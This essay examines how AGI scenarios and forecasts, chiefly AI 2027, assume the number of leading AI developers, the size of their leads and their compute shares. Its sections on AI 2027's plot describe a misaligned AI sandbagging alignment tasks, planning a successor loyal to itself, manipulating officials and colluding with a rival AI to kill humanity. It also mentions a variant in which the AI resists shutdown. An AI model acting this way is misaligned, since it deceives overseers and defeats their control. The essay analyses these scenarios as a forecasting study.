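# The number of leading AI developers assumed in AGI scenarios and forecasts

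## What a scenario can assume about the leading developers

The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, and most people who write about AGI use a similar definition. They describe its arrival in stories with dated events, sets of contrasting futures for governments to plan against, and forecasting questions with probabilities attached. In each of these, somebody has to build the AGI, and the writer has to decide, sometimes in no more than a parenthesis, how many other companies or states are close behind, how far behind they are, and whether they are still separate organisations at the end.

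### Basic terms

Superintelligence is the stage after AGI, and definitions of it differ. The glossary just mentioned defines it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, defines it as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A system could meet the second definition without surpassing humanity as a whole, and this difference affects what the first developer to reach superintelligence could do with it.

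Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes chips, the software that manages them and the surrounding infrastructure in the term. A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough compute can run the model, so a theft can suddenly eliminate much of a developer's lead. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A misaligned AI has behaviour, goals or values that differ from the intended ones, which is the reverse of alignment as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it.

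A leading developer is an organisation whose best AI, released or not, is close enough to the most capable AI to matter in the scenario. The lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

### Four assumptions inside "concentration"

It is tempting to treat concentration as a single dial. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does roughly this, with a scale from 1 to 5. At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs keep the public away from the best systems. At 5, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open models are about as good as closed ones, and everybody can afford the best. This is handy for a policy workshop, but it ties together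 things that can move separately. (Two companies in a price war would score low on one part of the scale and high on another.)

For comparing scenarios it helps to take the dial apart. A concentration assumption is whatever a scenario or forecast takes for granted about:

1. the number of leading developers;
2. the lead, in months;
3. the share of compute each developer controls;
4. mergers, meaning whether projects combine, or a government takes them over, before the end.

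The number of leading developers and the size of the leader's lead can vary independently, as two hypothetical worlds show. In the first, Five Firms, five companies work on frontier AI with a fifth of the compute each, and one is a year ahead of the other four. In the second, Two Firms, two companies have half the compute each and are equally advanced.

Two Firms is the more concentrated scenario by number of companies, but Five Firms is more concentrated by the size of the lead. If a company at the front finds signs that its newest model is misaligned, it may want to stop for three months to investigate. The leader in Five Firms could do that and still be nine months ahead when it started again, provided the others kept to their old pace. In Two Firms, the same pause would put the company three months behind its rival. However, a pact to slow everyone down would require only two companies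 to agree in Two Firms, compared with five in Five Firms.

Even the count of five depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts three months, the four followers won't reach the leader's starting point before it ends, and only the leader can affect the outcome. If it lasts five years, all five may well affect it, even though the companies and the gap between them are the same. For this reason, "single-leader" and "multi-leader" refer here to how many developers can determine the outcome when AGI arrives. A single-leader scenario may still include many other AI companies.

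If the four followers then merge, the leader has a fifth of the compute and its one rival has four fifths, even though nobody has trained a better model. Whether the leader keeps its one-year lead depends on how far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips.

Compute can also directly determine the number of developers. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government project that monopolised the necessary computing resources might amount to a de facto ban on frontier training runs elsewhere. The government would not need to outlaw private AGI, because private companies would lack the compute to train it.

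The size of a developer's lead depends on which competitor it is measured against. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, separates two such leads in the yes-or-no questions it used to build the scenarios in *The future of AI*. One is whether there is a "clear front-runner", which CFG defines as a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one. If an American company were one month ahead of a domestic rival and eighteen months ahead of any Chinese developer, the answer to both questions would be no. "The leader is far ahead" could describe either kind of lead, but the two call for different policies. A big lead over China leaves time for a national slowdown, but it doesn't help a company whose domestic rival is a month behind. CFG also asks separate questions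 about powerful open-weight models and about large government-backed projects in both countries.

### Stated, argued, tested

A writer can support any of these assumptions well or badly, and it's worth having names for the degrees of support.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* explicitly assumes that the US government has put all AGI development into one project under its direct control. It gives a reason to expect more government control, which is that officials are becoming aware of what AI means for national security, and acknowledges that this control could take many forms. It then picks the extreme end of the range and asks how to make such a project safe. This is acceptable because the advice is conditional, so a reader who thinks a single government project is unlikely can still accept all of it.

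An assumption is argued when the scenario gives reasons for it. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) rewrites *AI 2027* with closer competitors. Its reason is that several companies seemed to be jockeying for the lead at the start of 2026, and "it stands to reason" that this would continue through 2027. The argument is thin because it extends a current pattern into a period when the scenario itself has AI research speeding up enormously, which is probably when old patterns are least reliable.

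A tested assumption is one that the writer changes to see what else changes. Veld's scenario also does some of this. It gives the leading company two strong rivals only a month behind and keeps the original timeline, since changing too many things at once "would muddy the analysis". But Veld makes a second large change, in that the leader's misaligned AI no longer accepts being shut down, and some smaller ones, such as a somewhat more competent US government. So any difference in the ending can't be attributed to the extra rivals alone.

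A mathematical model can vary the number of developers while holding everything else fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which labs decide how much of their compute to put into research. In one version, adding labs makes each of them develop faster. In another, where each frontier carries a fixed hazard, the share of compute going to research can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. The model also covers an idealised form of open source, in which all labs publish their findings at once and work from one shared frontier. In that case, the labs slow to the pace they would keep if they coordinated. The labs' behaviour in this model therefore depends on whether they share their findings as well as on how many labs there are.

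A test like this shows how much a conclusion depends on the number of developers, but it can't establish what that number will be. The result also depends on the model. Here, one parameter's value was chosen so that racing labs put half their compute into research, and a different value might change the result.

These grades apply separately to each part of a concentration assumption. A writer may argue at length for a six-month lead and never explain why the scenario has only two companies.

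### Forecasts, illustrative stories and recommendations

How much support an assumption needs depends on the writer's purpose. The Government Office for Science distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures, and it's easy to criticise a writer for failing to describe one kind when they were describing another.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, with predictive accuracy as the goal, and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments) and feedback from over 100 people. Its assumption of a single leader should therefore be judged on how likely it is, and facts about real companies count as evidence for or against it.

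AI 2027 uses 2027 because it was the modal year in its forecasts, the single most likely one, although the median estimates were somewhat later. Similarly, a scenario can use the most likely option at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a scenario depends on five independent choices, and the writer picks an option with a 70% chance each time. The chance that all five come true is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Real choices aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. "One leader is the most likely case" is a much weaker claim than "there will be one leader", and a forecaster who makes only the weaker claim should also describe the alternatives.

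Shahar Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveys the tools people use for this kind of work and concludes that none of them can reliably predict the future of AI. Avin values them for widening the range of futures people consider and giving people a common language. Many scenarios aim only to do this.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains several illustrative stories, which are chosen for clarity. They are designed "to separate mechanisms", not to estimate how real institutions behave. In its scenario of global competition, no bloc of developers can sustain self-accelerating progress alone, but advances passing between the leading blocs raise the whole network's "reproduction number" to about 1.15. As with a contagious disease, the process feeds itself when this number is above 1. In this scenario, AGI arrives after about nine years and superintelligence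 about 4.4 years after that.

The scenario is somewhat open to the criticism that it doesn't isolate the effect of network structure, because it also assumes extra research effort and a longer delay before advances feed back into research. It would be silly, though, to object that real blocs don't have a reproduction number of 1.15.

Policy scenario sets are mostly illustrative too. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, and CFG describes its scenarios as "not predictive". CFG left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. So if three out of five scenarios had one dominant developer, that wouldn't indicate how likely that outcome is.

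Assumptions and predictions are sometimes hard to tell apart. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expects the frontier AI market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. The office asks readers not to take such findings as predictions, but this one is hard to read as anything else, and it needs evidence as any forecast would.

In a recommendation, the number of developers is a target. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would, if it went well, absorb the remaining private and national projects, taking the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The starting figure of four is a claim about the industry that can be checked. Defending the goal of one means arguing that a single project would be better, though the paper concedes it would be more bureaucratic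 than the market, and that governments could achieve it. Evidence that the world is heading towards a different number doesn't refute the proposal, because the proposal is meant to change that course.

Some works both forecast a merger of the leading developers and hope for one. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and the same series of essays argues that "The Free World Must Prevail". Such works need to show both that a merger is likely and that it is desirable, and a good argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for the other.

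### The cases

The works below differ in genre as much as in their numbers. One is a story, Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, offers $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative to its own scenario, and lists Clymer's story among the few that would meet its bar. Unlike the other works, the forecasting questions don't require choosing one leader, so forecasters can spread their probability over many possible winners.

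| Title | Date | Authors | Genre | Leaders assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Forecast and recommendation | Several labs, then one US government project racing China |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Early 2025 | Joshua Clymer | Illustrative story | One |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean; Scott Alexander rewrote the text | Forecast | One, with rivals three to nine months behind |
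| *The future of AI* | July 2025 | Bengüsu Özcan, Daan Juijn, Jakob Graabak, Sam Bogerd | Illustrative scenario set | Varies: one dominant developer or several |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | 2026 | Steven Veld | Illustrative variant of *AI 2027* | Three in the US, a month apart |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | UK Government Office for Science | Illustrative scenario set | Varies: from a few to many |
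| Questions about who reaches AGI first | Various | Forecasting platforms | Forecast | None fixed |

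## AI 2027: one leader with rivals three to nine months behind

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows one fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until it has built superintelligence. In two bracketed sentences, it explains that OpenBrain is fictional "to avoid singling out any one existing company" and assumes that the other companies are three to nine months behind.

The first sentence gives a reason for making up a name, but not for having only one such company. A writer who didn't want to single out OpenAI or Google could also have invented three companies a few weeks apart. The second sentence gives no source for the three to nine months. The story itself gives no argument for the lead over other US companies, although a footnote in a supplement on compute has a short one.

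AI 2027 simplifies China in the same way. It describes DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others as having strong AGI efforts, but replaces them all with one fictional company, DeepCent. Chinese AI research soon becomes centralised within the story too. The Chinese leadership starts to nationalise it in mid-2026, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and share their ideas, data and chips.

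### The gaps, stage by stage

AI 2027 tracks the race with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes progress from added compute, which the AI Futures Project estimates is about half of total progress before AI speeds up research.

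| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | – | – | 3–9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | – | Several match OpenBrain's current public model |
| Mid-2026 | – | About 6 months behind | – |
| January 2027 | 3 | – | – |
| February 2027 | – | Steals OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2 | – |
| June–July 2027 | 10 | – | US rivals approach what OpenBrain had in January |
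| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months behind, with a multiplier of 10 | – |
| September–October 2027 | 50 | 2 months behind | – |
| November 2027, race ending | – | 3 months behind | – |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | – | Level with OpenBrain | The top five US rivals have merged into OpenBrain |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | Close behind, with a multiplier of 150 | – |

DeepCent's six-month lag is the only gap that the story itself supports with evidence. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month before. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 some time before the launch. That's sensible, but it shows only that the gap was more than a month. It also corrects for the time OpenAI spent on an unreleased model but not for the time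 DeepSeek had R1 before publishing it, which was presumably at least a little while.

The theft of Agent-2 then helps bring DeepCent to within two months of OpenBrain, but DeepCent falls further behind in research because OpenBrain is progressing faster. In mid-2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is somewhere between 1.5 and 2, so DeepCent's six-month lag amounts to 9 to 12 months of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. In the two months before August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so the two-month lag amounts to between 20 and 50 months of progress at that pace.

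At first sight, the plot is consistent with the assumed gap between OpenBrain and its US rivals. In July 2027, the rivals release AIs approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. That is a gap of six months, in the middle of the assumed range.

However, this compares the rivals' products with a model that OpenBrain had not released. The project notes that a few months often pass between getting a result internally and releasing a model. If this is also true of the rivals, their best internal models in July may have been only three or four months behind. On the other hand, "approaching" means that the rivals had not quite reached that model's level. The text seems compatible with a lag of three to seven months, which is close to the original assumption.

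AI 2027 ranks OpenBrain's rivals in a strange order. By August, DeepCent is the closest competitor, even though it has a tenth of the world's compute and the other US companies have half between them. DeepCent is closer because it has a stolen model to build on, but the story also gives US rivals an easy way to learn OpenBrain's secrets. As late as May 2027, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on by word of mouth. In the story, only a spy for Beijing does so. If employees also told people at US rivals, those companies should be closer to OpenBrain than they are.

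### Who has the compute

In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and all US companies together have 70%. China has 10%, almost all of it used by DeepCent. The White House draws up a contingency plan in case America's lead is in danger. Under the plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct private industry for national defence, to take the datacenters of trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50%. The remaining US compute, 20% of the world total, is in small clusters, in critical use or otherwise too hard to gather.

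The compute figures come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), who co-wrote the scenario. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, units equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, and that the largest two or three developers will each have a 15–20% share by then. The supplement's wording could also mean a combined share, but its figures for individual companies rule that out.

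| Developer | Share of world AI compute used, end of 2024 | Projected share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google (AGI development) | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China (AGI development) | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta (AGI development) | 4% | 6% |

Dean acknowledges that these numbers are rough. xAI gets 12% in this projection but 9% in the section on ownership, although it supposedly uses only its own chips. Dean also assumes for this projection that OpenAI will be the leading company, and calls the result "just an illustration" of how compute would divide in that case, so OpenAI's 20% in the top row isn't evidence that it or any other company will lead. At the end of 2024, Google was using slightly more compute for AGI development than OpenAI had in total.

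AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slowness mainly to its lack of chips. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half the pace. By the same rule, a runner-up with four fifths of OpenBrain's compute and equally good AI models would move at about four fifths of the pace. If it started level and both speeds stayed constant, it would be about two and a half months behind after a year. Compute alone might therefore give a single leader a lead near the bottom of the three-to-nine-month range, but it would be hard to get a lead of six months or more this way.

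In the story, OpenBrain stays ahead of its US rivals by using its better AI to do research faster. Dean explains in a footnote that the forecast models a single leading company because a lead should compound, both by bringing in revenue to buy more compute and by speeding up the company's own research. Dean calls this "a relatively high point of uncertainty" and adds that the projections for the leading company can be viewed as covering "the top 1-3 AI companies".

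The concession in this footnote is significant because the scenario's plot works less well without a single leader. The compute forecast works equally well with three leading companies, each with 15–20% of the world's chips.

Chip ownership is spread even more evenly. Dean projects that Microsoft, Google and Amazon will each own about 18% of the world's AI compute in 2027, while the leading AI company will own about 6% and rent most of what it uses. OpenBrain therefore depends on a large cloud provider, but the provider appears only in a footnote and never tries to influence anything. A real provider would have a lot of bargaining power, and perhaps its own AI project.

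Speed also produces a single leader in the scenario. In the race ending, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later, in December. A US rival that followed exactly the same path would miss this decisive period even if its lag stayed at six months. When OpenBrain reached superintelligence, the rival would have what OpenBrain had in June: AIs that write all the code but still need the best human researchers for some of the judgement.

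A rival three months behind, however, has in December the equivalent of OpenBrain's September model, which is better at AI research than any human. The two ends of the assumed range therefore lead to different outcomes, and the scenario follows the nine-month end.

How much a nine-month lead matters also depends on the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project considers it plausible that the progress it describes for 2027 happens up to about five times slower or faster. At one-fifth the speed, nine months of that progress would take almost four years, long enough for every company three to nine months behind to pass through the same stages before the outcome was decided.

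### One model, one committee, one decision

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at roughly 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and it has come to treat the company's rules as a nuisance. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, some of them get better at certain alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that inspect its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. The evidence isn't conclusive, but the team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent system.

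In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government, alarmed by the memo and by OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4. The story splits here into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and the vote is 6–4 in both.

The assumption of one leader matters most here. The world's future depends on the goals of one AI and the votes of a ten-person committee, because nobody else has an AI of that kind. If a second US company had its own superhuman AI researcher, the committee's vote would settle only what OpenBrain did. Somebody would still have to find out whether the other company's AI was misaligned and persuade that company's managers to stop too.

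The argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause could hand the lead to China. It leaves out the other US companies, which is consistent with the scenario's lead times because DeepCent is the closest rival. But if the best US rival were three months behind, at the low end of the range, a long pause would let it overtake OpenBrain only a month after DeepCent did. The committee would then have to worry about a domestic race as well as the one with China, though the President could end the domestic race by law.

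### The two endings and their mergers

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue. The company makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and very good at office politics. China, now three months behind and worried about its own AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders advise the President against accepting, and he agrees.

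Agent-5 spends the following months becoming indispensable to officials. In early 2028 DeepCent's newest AI, which is mildly superhuman and misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each then encourages its country to build up weapons, and in 2029 they propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 inherits the two AIs' goals, though people believe it will look after both America and China. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

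The number of competitors in this ending therefore falls from two to one when their AIs merge. The US companies that were three to nine months behind play no part in it. They still have half the world's compute in August 2027, and AI 2027 doesn't describe what they do with it while OpenBrain's AI takes over the government.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, catches copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. Safer-1 is also weaker, speeding up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that time.

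To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act much as set out in the contingency plan. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the top five trailing US companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The five companies' leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new management structure. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

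By December, the slowdown has erased OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. But OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, up from twice as much before the merger. By February 2028 it is slightly ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150, and in April it has superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wrote this branch to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point. It presents the merger, like the rest of the scenario, as a forecast rather than advice.

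The slowdown ending has to assume that the merger goes smoothly, because without the other companies' chips OpenBrain would have to win back its lead with a much smaller advantage in compute. AI 2027 suggests that the five companies might cooperate because their leaders want to keep some power and have less faith in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. It also concedes, in a footnote to the contingency plan, that taking the datacenters from unwilling companies would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In the scenario, nobody sues and everyone accepts token payments. Companies six months behind in a race this fast might well take such a deal, but a company one month behind would have much more reason to hold out.

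The numbers in this branch also fit poorly with the assumed range. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so Safer-1's multiplier of 20 returns the company to roughly its July level. By November, a US company three months behind would have reached OpenBrain's August level. If its AIs helped its research as much as OpenBrain's had, it would already be slightly ahead of Safer-1, and the President would have less reason to give everyone's chips to OpenBrain. The story mentions only DeepCent as a threat at this point, which again makes sense only if the US rivals are well over three months behind.

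Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same companies with the same gaps and differ in the committee's decision, so they don't test the assumption about concentration. The US merger happens only in the slowdown ending, alongside a different AI, a larger safety team and a more cautious government. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the better outcome is due to having fewer companies.

### Rivals for OpenBrain to beat

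Critics of the scenario complain that OpenBrain's rivals exist only so that OpenBrain can outclass them, and the text makes this hard to dispute. In early 2026 several competitors match or beat OpenBrain's public model, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which is better. Late in 2026 the others "seemed to be catching up", and OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. In July 2027 rival US companies release their own automated coders and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. The President's support protects OpenBrain, which announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, again far ahead of everyone. DeepCent has a larger role, but it never takes the lead in the race ending, and in the slowdown ending it draws level only after OpenBrain has deliberately returned to a weaker model.

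Defenders reply that the rivals are still there but matter less, because their weaker AIs speed up their research less. This is a fair point about the plot, since a company that was six months ahead and held back its best models could answer every competing release with something better. OpenBrain's repeated victories follow from the assumed lead, so they neither show that the writers were biased nor support the assumption. A reader who comes away feeling that OpenBrain was bound to win got that impression from the bracketed sentence at the start, which states the assumed lead.

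Some critics suspect that the lead comes from OpenAI's view of itself. They note that a gap of three to nine months is very convenient for a company raising money and almost impossible for outsiders to disprove. Where the idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The difficulty of disproving it is a better objection, because outsiders can't compare models before they are released, although later releases give some indication of who had what and when.

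Critics say that OpenBrain is OpenAI under another name. Defenders reply that the plot would work just as well with a different company in the role. Dean's supplement partly supports this defence, since it makes OpenAI the leader only as an illustration and allows for Google or Meta to take its place. Critics answer that the choice of company would change the story, because Google, for example, would be more likely to use a much better model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public. That would also affect the gaps between developers, because everyone else in the story learns from the releases of Agent-1 and its successors how far behind they are.

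## Why a small lead might grow, and why it might not

AI 2027's single leader began as an extrapolation. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland recalled that OpenAI was probably ahead when work on the scenario started in early 2024, and that the natural default was to predict that this would continue. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the number of companies would have meant changing much else in the story, so the team kept the single leader. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely.

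There is a better argument for a single leader, and it doesn't depend on who was ahead in 2024. It is the compounding argument from Dean's footnote:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and better AI speeds it up more.
2. The company with the best AI keeps it in-house, so its rivals have to do their research with something worse.
3. The company therefore improves faster than its rivals, and the gap widens.
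4. The wider gap gives it a bigger advantage in the next round.

If this is right, a company could start a few weeks ahead and finish with no rivals worth mentioning.

Few people would dispute that AI speeds up AI research at least a little, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. People disagree about how far this goes. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), if AIs as good as top human researchers cost about as much to run as today's AIs, one leading developer's compute could already run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

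Keeping the best AI in-house can help a lead grow, because a released model can speed up everyone's research. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion (a burst of AI progress that feeds on itself), because they would rather use the resources to make faster progress.

### What a month is worth

In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent has a multiplier of 10. In one calendar month OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, meaning progress at the pace of researchers without AI help, and DeepCent makes 10. OpenBrain gains 15 months on its rival every month. (This assumes that the two would be equally fast without AI, which is generous to DeepCent, since it has half the chips.)

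By September OpenBrain's multiplier is 50, so a one-month lead is worth 50 months of ordinary progress, or a little over four years. In early 2026, when the multiplier was 1.5, the same lead was worth about six weeks.

These figures cover only progress in algorithms. The other half of ordinary progress comes from added compute, which keeps growing at its normal speed in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If both companies add compute equally fast, the 15 months of algorithmic progress that OpenBrain gains each month amounts to about seven and a half months of overall progress, which is still a large gain.

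Two companies that are close in time may be far apart in what their AIs can do. Hardly anyone will notice a four-week lead in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one, the first company's AI might be doing the work of the best human researchers while the second company's AI still needs those researchers to tell it what to try. The number of leaders therefore depends on the speed of takeoff.

### Growing in capability, growing in months

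The gap in capability can grow without the lead in months growing too. If a follower has as many chips and as good a staff as the leader but is two months behind, it gets each new AI, and the speed-up that comes with it, two months after the leader did. Similarly, if two cars pull away from a traffic light two seconds apart and accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every lamp post two seconds after the first.

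The numbers in AI 2027 fit this account fairly well. OpenBrain has a multiplier of 10 in June, and DeepCent has the same multiplier in August, when it is two months behind. In the race ending, the lead has grown to three months by November, as one would expect from DeepCent's shortage of chips.

A lead measured in months grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to get through the same stage of development. Having less compute would slow the follower, partly because a company with fewer chips can run fewer copies of its AI researchers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, raises the possibility that this widens the capability gap between companies even if their shares of compute stay fixed. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as maybe noticeable but not yet game-changing.

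Lifland suggests ways a lead in AI could turn into a lead in compute. Better AI gets more value out of every chip, so the leader might buy chips from companies whose AIs are worse. It might also attract better staff, lobby more effectively, or become the government's favourite, and Lifland thinks a favourite could probably crush competitors whose AIs were nearly as good. Lifland is unsure about all this, which seems right, since a rival a month behind has its own investors and lobbyists and would presumably be reluctant to sell the chips it needs to catch up.

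A lead can also compound without any speed-up in research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a leader and a follower that use data from their users to improve their products and use their profits to build more infrastructure. The simulations cover a wide range of assumptions and fall into two groups. In one, the early lead erodes because technology spreads and investment is hard to adjust quickly. In the other, the feedback from data and profits passes a threshold and a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The author's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that this feedback might continue even if the leader's and follower's AIs became equally good. The simulations help show what the outcome depends on, but they can't show which group the real world belongs to.

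The two kinds of compounding also interfere with each other. A company that keeps its best AI in-house has a research advantage, but it gives up the users, data and revenue that a release would bring. OpenBrain avoids this choice by releasing cheaper models, but only because it is already well ahead.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each month of ordinary progress adds less than the one before. OpenBrain's gain of 15 months over DeepCent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the extra months come when fewer easy ideas are left.

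Lifland says the team made a related mistake in its model for forecasting when AI would automate coding. The team assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast. Lifland illustrates the problem with an imagined AI that speeds up research a millionfold when algorithms are already almost as efficient as they can be. It would make very little progress because there would be almost nothing left to find.

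AI 2027 includes a less extreme example. With a multiplier of 100, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 would at first halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AIs at that speed would run out after 18 to 37 days. A follower one month behind would then catch up about a month after the leader ran out. The leader's advantage would be enormous but short, and it would matter only if the leader used that month to do something its rival couldn't undo.

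Whether progress speeds up or slows down before it reaches such limits depends on whether better AI boosts research faster than the remaining problems get harder. In the simplified version of the AI Futures Project's newer model that Lifland describes, this depends on two numbers, M and β. Both are defined using software efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. When efficiency rises tenfold, the better AI multiplies the company's research effort by 10^M. For efficiency to rise tenfold again, the company's accumulated stock of research has to grow by a factor of 10^β. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β.

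With chips held fixed, the growth rate of efficiency in this model is proportional to efficiency raised to the power M − β. If M is 0.3 above β, every tenfold improvement in efficiency doubles the growth rate, so the ratio of the leader's efficiency to that of a follower two months behind keeps growing. If M is 0.3 below β, every tenfold improvement halves the growth rate, and the ratio shrinks toward one. The first case would look like a single-leader world and the second like a tie, even though the lead stays at two months in both.

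Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback from automating AI R&D could overcome diminishing returns and cause a software intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a simulation that allows for uncertainty in every input produces such an explosion in 49% of its runs. The best current guess is therefore that the feedback is about as likely as not to overcome diminishing returns.

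That paper also objects to models that treat research as one quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently AI does them. The distinction matters for followers because running more copies of an AI can make up for inefficiency, but probably not for a task that the AI can't do at all.

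*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, accounts for diminishing returns. It estimates how long each stage of takeoff would take humans working alone on a fixed supply of chips, and then how much AI would speed it up.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) | – |
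| AI matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The work gets about five times harder at each stage, but the multiplier goes up by at least as much. On the median dates, a rival four months behind would have an AI as good as the best human researcher just as the leader got one that was vastly better. At the slow end of the ranges, where the later stages take years or decades, four months would hardly matter. The forecast covers only the leading project, so it can show how much a given lead would matter but not whether the lead would last.

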